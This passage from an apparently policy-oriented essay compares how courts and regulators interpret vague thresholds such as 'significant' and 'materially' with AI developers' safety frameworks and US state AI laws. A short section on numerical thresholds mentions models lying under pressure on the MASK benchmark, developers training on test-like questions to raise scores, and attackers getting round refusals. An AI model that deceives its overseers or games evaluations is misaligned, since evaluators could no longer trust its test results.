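The guidelines appear to have reduced disparity, though by less than the narrow ranges might suggest. The gap between judges fell by about a third relative to sentence length, but only by a fifth in months, because sentences became longer. Congress was also introducing mandatory minimum sentences at the time, which may explain part of the reduction.

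When judges regained their discretion, disparity doubled by Yang's measure. Appeal courts had also lost some of their power to correct unusual sentences, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Some judges used their discretion much more than others. Yang cites a study of ten Boston judges by the law professor Ryan Scott. Some continued to sentence below the recommended range in about 16% of cases, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%.

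These gaps are all much smaller than the range of 3 to 20 years in the 1974 experiment, mainly because comparing averages misses most disagreements about individual cases. Suppose one judge gives every fraudster 2 years and every drug dealer 6, while another does the reverse, and each sentences equal numbers of both. Both judges average 4 years, so a study based on random assignment would find no disparity, although every defendant would have received a sentence 4 years longer or shorter from the other judge. Since few judges in the 1974 experiment were consistently harsh or lenient, such cancelling out was probably common.

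The same problem could arise when comparing AI developers. Two companies might classify the same share of models as dangerous but disagree about which ones. A regulator who compared only the shares would wrongly conclude that the companies applied their thresholds in the same way.

### How far lawyers agree when they read the same text

Lawyers can often disagree even when they don't have to assess a defendant or choose a sentence. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked whether passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two of the paper's authors, both trained in French civil law, independently judged 1,015 pairs of passages and articles. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33.

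One lawyer said yes to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%. This difference in strictness explains about half of their 339 disagreements. If the more generous lawyer had withdrawn 173 of the disputed yes answers to match the other's total, 166 disagreements would have remained. A common cut-off would therefore have helped, but the lawyers would still have differed over which passages qualified.

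The researchers deliberately made the sample difficult by keeping only pairs that an AI model had judged to be implicit citations. In a control sample of 100 pairs that the model had rejected, the two lawyers agreed on 98, but kappa was zero because one of them never answered yes. A third lawyer settled the disputes in the main sample and answered no in 92.6% of them. Many of the disputed passages recited facts or a party's claims, and reciting these is hard to distinguish from applying a rule when a court does both in one sentence.

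Training can raise agreement, but more for some concepts than others. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) trained law students to analyse the reasoning in 272 decisions from the top Czech courts, a project that took more than 1,000 hours. The students agreed fairly well on whether a whole decision was formalistic, meaning that it stuck closely to legal texts and rules and gave little weight to purpose or fairness (kappa 0.65). They agreed almost perfectly on whether a paragraph relied on earlier cases (about 0.95 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha), but poorly on whether it argued from practical consequences (about 0.2).

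Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, extra examples and flowcharts for the categories that caused disagreement, but these helped only modestly. They considered most of the disagreements reasonable and concluded that the problem lay in the concepts rather than the instructions. An argument about consequences can be harder to identify than a reference to an earlier case, because it may be implied rather than written on the page. Evaluators judging "significant uplift" could similarly agree easily on whether a participant finished a task, but not on whether the model's help would matter to an attacker.

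### When different outcomes are defensible

Some disparity may reflect real differences between cases. Random assignment balances caseloads only on average, and a judge who has heard few cases may have had unusual ones. But if every judge heard 100 Colombian asylum claims and applied the same standard, under which 36% of claims succeed (the national average), about 19 judges in 20 would have grant rates between 27% and 45%. Rates of 5% and 88% are far outside that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

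A better defence is that judges can legitimately disagree about values. Before the guidelines, one judge might have imprisoned a tax evader to deter others, while another gave him probation because he was unlikely to reoffend. Congress had not ranked deterrence above rehabilitation, so neither would have made a legal mistake. In a 2010 survey that Yang reports, 75% of federal trial judges thought the advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the binding ones. Judges have an interest in keeping their discretion, but they also see case details that a sentencing grid leaves out.

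Anderson and colleagues distinguish disparity, which depends on who decides, from variation between cases, which may or may not be justified. Under the binding guidelines, crack cocaine carried much longer sentences than the same weight of powder cocaine. That rule caused no disparity in this sense if every judge applied it, but a consistent rule can still be unjust. Some of the judges' discretion also moved to prosecutors, who remained free to choose charges and whose decisions are harder to see. Yang found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimum sentences was a prominent source of disparity.

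Differences in values do not easily explain all the results of the 1974 experiment. A judge who believed strongly in deterrence should have been fairly harsh throughout, yet almost every judge was sometimes harsh and sometimes lenient. Judges may have held different views about different crimes, but the researchers found no such pattern. Even a principled disagreement is hard to justify to the defendant, who did not choose the judge. People at risk from a biological attack similarly have no say in which company's evaluators assess a dangerous model.

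### Benzene and the one-in-a-thousand risk

Courts can make a vague word more definite without defining it, by saying how it applies to particular cases. The US Supreme Court did this for "significant" in a 1980 dispute over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was known to be safe. The oil industry objected that OSHA had not shown that the old limit was dangerous.

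The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that OSHA must first find a "significant risk" at the current level. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to draw the line, and added that it did not have to calculate risks exactly and could err on the side of protecting workers.

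The two examples differ by a factor of a million, so on their own they settle only extreme cases. But OSHA adopted the higher figure as a benchmark and has treated a risk of one death per thousand workers over a 45-year career as significant. OSHA added the 45-year period because Stevens had not said how long the exposure lasted. In 1987 OSHA reintroduced the limit of 1 part per million, after estimating that the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers. That risk was almost a hundred times the benchmark, and so significant on any plausible reading.

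OSHA estimated that even the new limit would leave a risk of about 10 per thousand. It therefore had to show a "significant" risk before it could regulate, but how far it could go depended on what was feasible for industry. The benchmark is also specific to OSHA. The US Environmental Protection Agency, working under other laws, has often aimed for cancer risks between one in ten thousand and one in a million.

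Anthropic's two bounds on uplift for Claude Opus 4 similarly left a range between them undecided. That range was far narrower than the Court's, but Anthropic had chosen both figures itself.

### Materiality and what investors already know

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders complained that a proxy statement, the document sent to them before a vote, had left out facts about a buyer's influence over the company. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

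"Substantial likelihood" is no more precise than "material", but the rest of the test specifies whose view counts and what decision that person has to make, which "material" alone does not. The Court also explained that the missing fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, which makes the information investors already have the baseline. A fact that every investor already knows is therefore not material, however important it is. Similarly, a model that repeats what novices can easily find elsewhere provides little uplift.

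In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied that it was negotiating a merger. Some courts had held that merger talks became material only when the parties agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and chose to consider both the probability of the merger and its size. A 10% chance of a deal that would transform a company could therefore be material, while a 90% chance of a minor purchase might not be. The Court accepted that a clear rule would be easier to follow, but thought this did not justify ignoring the law's purpose.

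In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had predicted strong growth without disclosing reports that people had lost their sense of smell after using its best-selling cold remedy. The company argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to show a statistically significant link. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too.

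The Court did not hold that every complaint is material. Companies, and later judges, have to consider the source, content and context of the reports. The justices were also deciding only whether the investors' allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. Still, the Court's reasoning applies well to small trials of AI models, where a cautious regulator might reasonably want to know about a large gain that is not statistically significant.

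Materiality thus remains a matter of judgement after decades of litigation. Accountants often treat errors below 5% of a company's profit as immaterial. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted this as a first step but warned against relying on it alone. A smaller error can matter if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

### Two meanings of "substantially"

In England and Wales, a person who kills may be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder if, among other conditions, an abnormality of mental functioning "substantially impaired" their ability to understand the act, form a rational judgement or exercise self-control. A jury convicted Mark Golds of murder for killing his partner. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judge should have explained "substantially" to the jury.

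The UK Supreme Court observed in *R v Golds* (2016) that "substantial" has two ordinary meanings. It can mean real rather than imaginary, so that anything more than trivial qualifies, or it can mean important or weighty. A moderate impairment would satisfy only the first meaning, and the Court chose the second. It held that judges need not normally define the word, but should tell jurors who might misunderstand it that an impairment is not substantial merely because it is more than trivial.

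The ruling removed an ambiguity but not the vagueness. Jurors now know that the impairment must be weighty, but they still have to decide how weighty. AI policies and laws could have the same ambiguity. An evaluator who reads "substantially contribute" as "more than trivially contribute" will flag many more models than one who reads it as "make an important contribution", even if they agree on exactly how much each model helps.

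### What courts have and AI evaluators lack

Each of these disputes reached a higher court because someone could appeal. The ruling then bound lower courts, including judges who would have preferred another test. No competitor or member of the public can appeal Anthropic's decision to place Claude Mythos 5.2 below its research threshold, and METR can criticise the decision but not change it.

Judges also publish reasons that later judges can use. The justices in *Matrixx* could see why the Court had rejected the "might" test in 1976 and the simple rule for mergers in 1988. AI developers publish reasons too, but often without the underlying evidence, so an evaluator at another company learns much less from them than a judge does from a full record.

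Courts also have far more cases. Yang's data cover more than 600,000 defendants over ten years. AI developers might produce a few hundred assessments in that time, spread across different policies and several kinds of danger, and few of these would involve the same borderline question.

The asylum system shows that a large caseload and a right of appeal do not guarantee consistency. Appeal courts are best at settling questions of law, such as which meaning of "substantially" applies. They are less able to correct a judge who disbelieves too many witnesses, because only the judge heard the testimony. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that review by the immigration appeals board had weakened, and recommended more independent appeals and better training. Juries give no reasons, so one jury's verdict on whether an impairment was substantial does not help the next jury decide.

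Courts are also slow. OSHA issued its new benzene limit in 1987, seven years after the benzene decision, and the old limit remained in force until then. The new limit was still useful because benzene, unlike frontier AI models, does not change from year to year.

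## When a law is too vague: material contribution and material influence in US state AI laws

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague. This void-for-vagueness doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law is too vague if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

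*Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971) concerned notice. The city had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and annoy passers-by. The Supreme Court reasoned that some people are annoyed by conduct that doesn't annoy others, so nobody could tell in advance what the ordinance prohibited. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the problem was enforcement. California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification, and officers had stopped Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years. The Court struck down the law because it let each officer decide which identification was credible.

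Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant laws, and can often ask a regulator what a term means. Civil penalties also do less harm than prison if somebody misreads the law. But courts apply a stricter test when a vague law might discourage protected speech.

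AI developers are the kind of business the Court had in mind, since they employ lawyers and talk to regulators. The main penalties in the state AI laws are also civil. Both facts make a vagueness challenge to a word such as "materially" harder to win.

### *Johnson* and the imagined crime

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law after years of disagreement about how to apply it. A felon caught with a gun normally faced at most ten years in prison, but the minimum was 15 years for a felon with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition of a violent felony included any crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

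Under the Court's earlier rulings, judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was, and could not consider what the defendant had actually done. For attempted burglary, one judge might picture a burglar who fights the homeowner, while another pictures one who runs away when somebody shouts. The Court objected to the combination of uncertainty about how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime and uncertainty about how much risk was enough.

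The Court had tried to explain the clause in four earlier cases, and lower courts still disagreed about it, which the Court took as evidence of vagueness. Even clear laws produce close cases, so disagreement over whether a particular crime qualified was weak evidence. The Court was more concerned that judges disagreed about what question to ask and which factors to consider.

Dozens of laws use words of degree such as "substantial risk", and the Court did not doubt that these laws were generally constitutional when applied to what somebody actually did. Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, it struck down a provision that used the words "substantial risk" because judges again had to apply them to an imagined ordinary case. *Dimaya* was a deportation case, which is civil, but the Court used the stricter criminal test because deportation is so severe. A vague law can therefore face that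 test even if it is civil.

### The imagined novice

No court has yet compared "significant uplift to a novice" with the clause in *Johnson*, so this comparison is an analogy, not a statement of the law. The phrase has both uncertainties that troubled the Court, since evaluators must decide how to measure uplift and how much is enough. They must also imagine the novice, and one evaluator may picture a biology graduate with a year and a rented laboratory, while another pictures a hobbyist with a kitchen and a weekend.

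A trial with real participants makes the exercise much less imaginary. Hong and colleagues observed 153 people attempting laboratory work, whereas judges had no agreed way to find out what an ordinary burglary involves. A law can also depend on an imaginary person without being too vague, since juries have long asked what a reasonable driver would have done.

The kind of disagreement matters more. Evaluators who use different baselines, or who calculate a ratio rather than a difference, disagree about what question to ask, which is the kind of disagreement that mattered in *Johnson*. If a law specified the user, the baseline, the task and the measure, evaluators might still disagree about whether a ratio of 1.9 was significant, but that would be an ordinary close case. The phrase on its own therefore resembles the clause the Court struck down, but specifying a test would make it resemble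 the "substantial risk" laws the Court accepted.

Even the bare phrase might survive a vagueness challenge in a statute that imposed only civil penalties on a few large companies. Courts use the vagueness doctrine to strike down some of the worst laws, but officials can still disagree about how to apply the laws that survive. For example, "well-founded fear" remains the test for asylum, although grant rates vary enormously between judges in the same court.

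### Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed limit

A law that applies a word of degree to real conduct can still be too vague, as happened in Montana. From December 1995, the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on the open highway. Drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given factors such as traffic, brakes, the road surface and visibility. In March 1996, a patrolman stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour. The officer thought this was too fast for a narrow, hilly road, but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

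In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held, four to three, that the rule violated the state constitution. The majority thought an average driver would have no idea how fast he could legally drive, and that the rule left police, judges and juries to decide what speed was too fast. Montana's legislature set numerical limits the following year.

Measuring Stanko's speed more accurately would not have helped, because the law did not make clear which speeds were illegal. However, *Stanko* is weak authority against AI laws. It concerned a criminal offence, it binds only Montana's courts, and many other states still require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed as well as obey numerical limits.

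### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to harm above the numerical limits given earlier. The harm must also result from one of several kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

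Suppose a well-funded group spends a year making a weapon that kills 60 people, and a model saves it three weeks. The model probably contributed materially if "materially" means "more than trivially", but probably not if it means that the attack would have failed or been much smaller without the model. The UK Supreme Court faced a similar choice between meanings of "substantially" in *R v Golds*, but no court has yet decided what "materially" means in SB 53.

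The statute partly defines the baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar" form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer could defend itself by pointing to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot. This is clearer than many company policies, although evaluators could still disagree about whether a textbook and a model's step-by-step tutoring provide substantially similar information.

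The vagueness is less dangerous than it would be in a ban, because SB 53 does not forbid developers to release models that pose a catastrophic risk. The definition mainly determines which risks they must assess and disclose. A company that reads "materially contribute" too narrowly might fail to report a risk, but it would not have to withdraw its model because a regulator preferred a broader reading.

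New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that ban and brought the text close to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. The similar wording should make compliance easier for developers, but the two states could still reach different decisions because each has its own attorney general and courts. A California ruling on "materially contribute" would not bind a New York judge.

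### When a company's own policy gains legal force

SB 53 also gives legal force to wording that developers write themselves. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. If a developer fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A word such as "significantly" in a framework can therefore become part of a legal duty, even though the state never defined it.

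The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's failure to keep its published privacy promises as a deceptive practice. But privacy promises, such as never selling customers' data, are often easier to check. A company that promises stronger safeguards for models with significant uplift can dispute whether a model's uplift was significant, and therefore whether the promise applied.

This gives developers a reason to stay vague. Two companies might each test a model that raises novices' success rate to 2.1 times what it was with 2023 tools, then release it without extra safeguards. The first company's framework requires safeguards if the rate at least doubles, and the second's requires them if the uplift is "significant". The attorney general could use the first company's own records to prove a violation. The second company could argue that 2.1 is not significant, and might win. The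 more precise company takes the greater legal risk, even though its policy is easier for the public to check.

Courts could reduce this advantage. In contract disputes, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and a California court might treat a safety framework the same way. A developer would also have trouble claiming that it lacked fair notice of words it chose itself. It could still object to arbitrary enforcement, for example if the attorney general penalised one company for a reading that other companies used without penalty.

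The outcome would also depend on the burden of proof. When Anthropic refitted its statistical model for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the results reached its threshold for research acceleration. If a binding framework contained that threshold, and the refits were a fair guide to probability, the state would probably lose under the usual civil standard, which requires it to show that its claim is more likely true than not. The state would have a much stronger case if the framework required safeguards unless the developer could rule out crossing the threshold.

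A developer can choose which document carries this legal weight. Anthropic has published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 and describes its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. Developers can also revise their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 protects reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance, which should reassure a company that honestly misjudges a borderline model. But this protection covers what the company says about following its framework and does not clearly excuse a failure to follow it.

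### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's legislators replaced their vague threshold before anyone enforced it. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, their 2024 law covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions, which are those that affect people's access to things such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The law defined a substantial factor as one that assists in making the decision and can alter its outcome. This definition covers much weaker influences than "substantial" suggests in ordinary English.

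Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. The tool's output must be "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision", where "de minimis" means too small to matter. The output must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" the decision is made. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

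The old definition depended on what an output was capable of doing, which an evaluator could often judge from the tool's design. The new one depends on what the output did, so the evaluator has to compare the decision with one made without the tool. The list after "including" complicates this comparison. Suppose a manager uses a ranking to decide which applications to read first, reads all of them, and hires the person she would have hired anyway. The ranking changed how she made the decision but not the outcome. One regulator could find material influence because ranking is on the list, while another could find none because the same person got the job.

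If the law applies, the employer or lender must tell people that it uses the tool. After an adverse decision, it must also explain the tool's role within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The EU AI Act's high-risk exemption also depends on whether a system materially influences a decision, but the same tool could qualify for that exemption and still trigger duties in Colorado.

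### How small is "de minimis"?

The Colorado statute allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two standards. A "trivial impact" standard would treat an output as de minimis only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more. A "substantial factor" standard would treat an output as de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. This second standard would bring back a phrase that legislators had just dropped and give it a more demanding meaning.

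An invented hiring decision shows how far apart the two standards are. An employer scores applicants out of 100 and hires those who reach 65. Interviews are worth 70 points, references 20 and an AI assessment 10. One applicant receives

44 (interview) + 13 (references) + 2 (AI assessment) = 59

and is rejected. An AI score of 8 would have brought the total to 65. Under the trivial impact standard, the assessment would probably count as a material influence, because a better score would have changed the outcome. Under the substantial factor standard, the employer could reply that interviews counted for seven times as much, and that the applicant's other marks were also slightly below the required level, at 57 out of 90.

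Both standards contain the same presumption. Colorado would presume that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, if the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and if the decision was consistent with it. Officials could easily agree on these facts, so the presumption is more predictable than the definition alone.

The drawback is that people and tools often agree without influencing each other. Suppose a manager and a tool each reject 80% of applicants, and their judgements are unrelated. They will still agree in

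0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. If the manager looked at the score but ignored it, the presumption would still apply to more than two-thirds of her decisions. She could try to rebut it, but the evidence she needs depends on the standard. Under the trivial impact standard, it would help to have recorded her own judgement before seeing the score. Under the substantial factor standard, she could look at the score first and then show that she had analysed substantial other information, and had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself.

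After receiving more than 60 comments, the department issued an interim draft on 6 October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The draft kept the presumption and added examples. As the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains, a promotion tool that scores candidates would trigger the presumption even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read their files. So would a tool that ranked applicants without scoring them. Examples like these help most with common products, and an employer can check its own tool against them without hiring an expert.

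Participants at the public hearing on 26 October were particularly divided over cases in which a tool and an independent human reviewer reach the same result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Some wanted the test to be whether the person relied on the tool. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of influence but much harder to observe, because a manager may not know how far a score affected her opinion of a candidate.

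The department adopted final rules in late November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that, under these rules, a tool may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews its output, if the output filters, organises or narrows the information considered, or if the tool makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. By this description, the rules are broad, but "may" leaves room for argument. The statute also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for certain kinds of human review, so regulators could still disagree about whether the law covers a tool that organises job applications.

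Clearer rules in Colorado will not produce the same results in other states. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, objected that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, which covers tools that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two thresholds "vastly different". An employer that considers an AI ranking alongside interviews and references could easily have duties in Colorado but none under California's rules for automated decisions. That difference comes from the states' policy choices, so better definitions would make it clearer but would not remove it.

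Colorado has also limited who can interpret its threshold. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so local prosecutors cannot adopt different readings. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if the attorney general considers a fix possible. This reduces the problem of fair notice, because a company that misread "materially" can learn of its mistake before facing a penalty. But the notice is not required for knowing or repeated violations.

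Giving one official so much discretion makes arbitrary enforcement a greater concern. The attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise neither defines the phrase nor binds future decisions. The objection is partly self-interested, since the Chamber also wants a longer delay, but it is sound because a promise to enforce a vague law leniently does not tell a company what the law requires.

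### The xAI lawsuits

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, has challenged AI laws in Colorado and California. In April 2026 it sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's 2024 law. The company argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. It also argued that this vagueness invited arbitrary enforcement because only the attorney general could enforce the law. The complaint thus raised both parts of the doctrine. It also alleged that the law violated free speech, and vague laws that restrict speech face the stricter test.

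The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department based its argument on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, not on vagueness. It claimed that the law would force developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics, while permitting discrimination meant to promote diversity.

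No judge has ruled on these claims. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause because legislators were likely to change the law. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred enforcement until 14 days after the court decides xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that the order also covers the replacement law but does not invalidate either statute. The order does not address whether the terms of either statute are too vague.

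xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists vagueness among the claims, alongside compelled speech and the taking of property. People could easily disagree about what counts as a "high-level summary", since a developer could summarise the same data in a paragraph or in 50 pages.

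Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". A developer challenging "materially contribute" might do better if it could point to a real model and show that it could not tell which duties applied. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge refused emergency relief but did not uphold the law itself. The case continues, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports an appeal to the regional federal appeals court.

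The Colorado case may soon test "materially influence" directly. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI may amend its complaint and has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to seek an injunction, which puts the deadline in the second half of December. None of the three terms that xAI originally called undefined appears in the new statute, so a renewed vagueness claim would have to challenge a different term. "Materially influence" would be harder to challenge, because it has a statutory definition, official rules and a period for correcting mistakes. If xAI seeks an injunction, companies will have to start applying the term on 1 January 2027 without knowing when the attorney general may begin to enforce it.

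## Ways to make judgements more consistent, and what they cost

Colorado's regulators used presumptions and examples to make "materially influence" more predictable. In other fields, people have replaced vague words with numbers, trained raters, or given the decision to panels and, more recently, language models. Many of these methods raise agreement, but some do so by changing what is being judged.

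### Replacing the word with a number

Competition authorities have used a number for "significant" since 1982. To judge whether a merger would harm competition, they must first decide which products compete with each other. Under the test proposed in the US Justice Department's merger guidelines of that year, the authority considers whether a hypothetical company that controlled every product in a possible market could profitably impose a "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price", usually 5% for a year. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is too narrow, and the authority adds the next closest substitute.

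How many customers are too many depends on the profit margin:

break-even loss of sales = price increase ÷ (price increase + profit margin)

With a margin of 45%, the break-even loss is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 10% of sales. A 5% price increase is therefore profitable if it would drive away 8% of sales, but not if it would drive away 12%. Economists still argue about how many customers would leave, but no longer need to argue about what "significant" means.

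The 5% test can give a misleading answer if it starts from the wrong price. In a 1956 case, the US Supreme Court found that du Pont did not have a monopoly of cellophane, because buyers could switch to other flexible wrapping. Critics replied that buyers were willing to switch only because du Pont was already charging a monopoly price. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would reduce its profit, so a test that starts from that price will always seem to show that it has competitors. An uplift test of five percentage points would have a similar flaw if the baseline included chatbots as dangerous as the model being tested.

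The test also fails for free products, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. The European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition suggests asking about a small but significant decrease in quality instead, but this leaves "significant" without a number to define it.

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law requires companies to report "significant" incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. In October 2024 the Commission adopted numerical criteria for cloud services, online marketplaces and other digital businesses. An incident is significant if it causes a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a cloud service, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes also counts.

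Two engineers with the same logs should agree on whether an outage lasted 30 minutes, but duration can be a poor measure of how much an outage matters. A 29-minute outage that cuts off a hospital's patient records does not meet the time criterion, while a 31-minute outage of a photo archive at night does. The Commission also kept vague terms for harms that are harder to count, such as "considerable damage" to a person's health. To prevent one way of avoiding the rule, it requires companies to add up the losses from incidents that recur within six months with the same apparent cause.

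These numbers suit NIS2 because outages are common and easy to time, and reporting a trivial incident wastes only some staff time. Mistakes from a numerical threshold for AI models would do more damage, since a dangerous model could be cleared or a harmless one held back.

xAI has used numbers more boldly than most AI developers. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model is acceptable for deployment if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Another criterion is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true.

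Evaluators would usually agree on whether a model passes. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error near 50% is about three percentage points, so only models close to the threshold would be in doubt. But it is hard to see why a model that lies in 49% of test cases should count as acceptably safe. The other criterion measures how often a model refuses, which is a poor measure of how much it could help an attacker who gets round the refusals. If a model answers 4% of restricted queries and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

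A developer can also improve a score without making the model safer, for instance by training it on questions that resemble the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. The EU's compute presumption has the same weakness, since a developer can train a model using just less compute than the threshold.

Most developers have the opposite problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Developers often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and attached no measurable condition, numerical or verbal.

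The median overall score was 18%, but a developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Some of the vagueness therefore seems avoidable with methods that developers already use.

### A size that matters to the people affected

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they began measuring pain and breathlessness with questionnaires. A change could be statistically significant but too small for patients to notice. In 1989 Roman Jaeschke, Joel Singer and Gordon Guyatt proposed as a standard the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, leaving aside side effects and excessive cost.

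Researchers often estimate the smallest change that matters to patients by asking them to fill in a questionnaire before and after treatment and to say whether they feel better. The estimate is the average change in score among those who feel slightly better. For patients with chronic heart and lung disease, Jaeschke and colleagues put it at about half a point per question on a seven-point scale.

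Asking patients helps justify the number, but it does not produce one stable figure. *Pain relief that matters to patients* (Olsen and colleagues, 2017), a review of acute pain studies, found estimates ranging from 8 to 40 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Much of the variation came from differences in how much pain patients had at the start.

It is harder to apply this approach to uplift, because potential victims cannot report that a new model has made them slightly less safe. Officials could instead start from the smallest increase in expected deaths that would justify stronger safeguards:

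smallest important uplift = tolerable extra deaths per year ÷ (attempts per year × deaths per successful attempt)

Suppose officials would tolerate at most 10 extra expected deaths a year, five groups attempt an attack each year, and a success kills 10,000 people. The smallest important uplift is

10 ÷ (5 × 10,000) = 0.0002

or 0.02 percentage points. If there is only one attempt every ten years and a success kills 1,000 people, the answer is 10 percentage points, 500 times as large.

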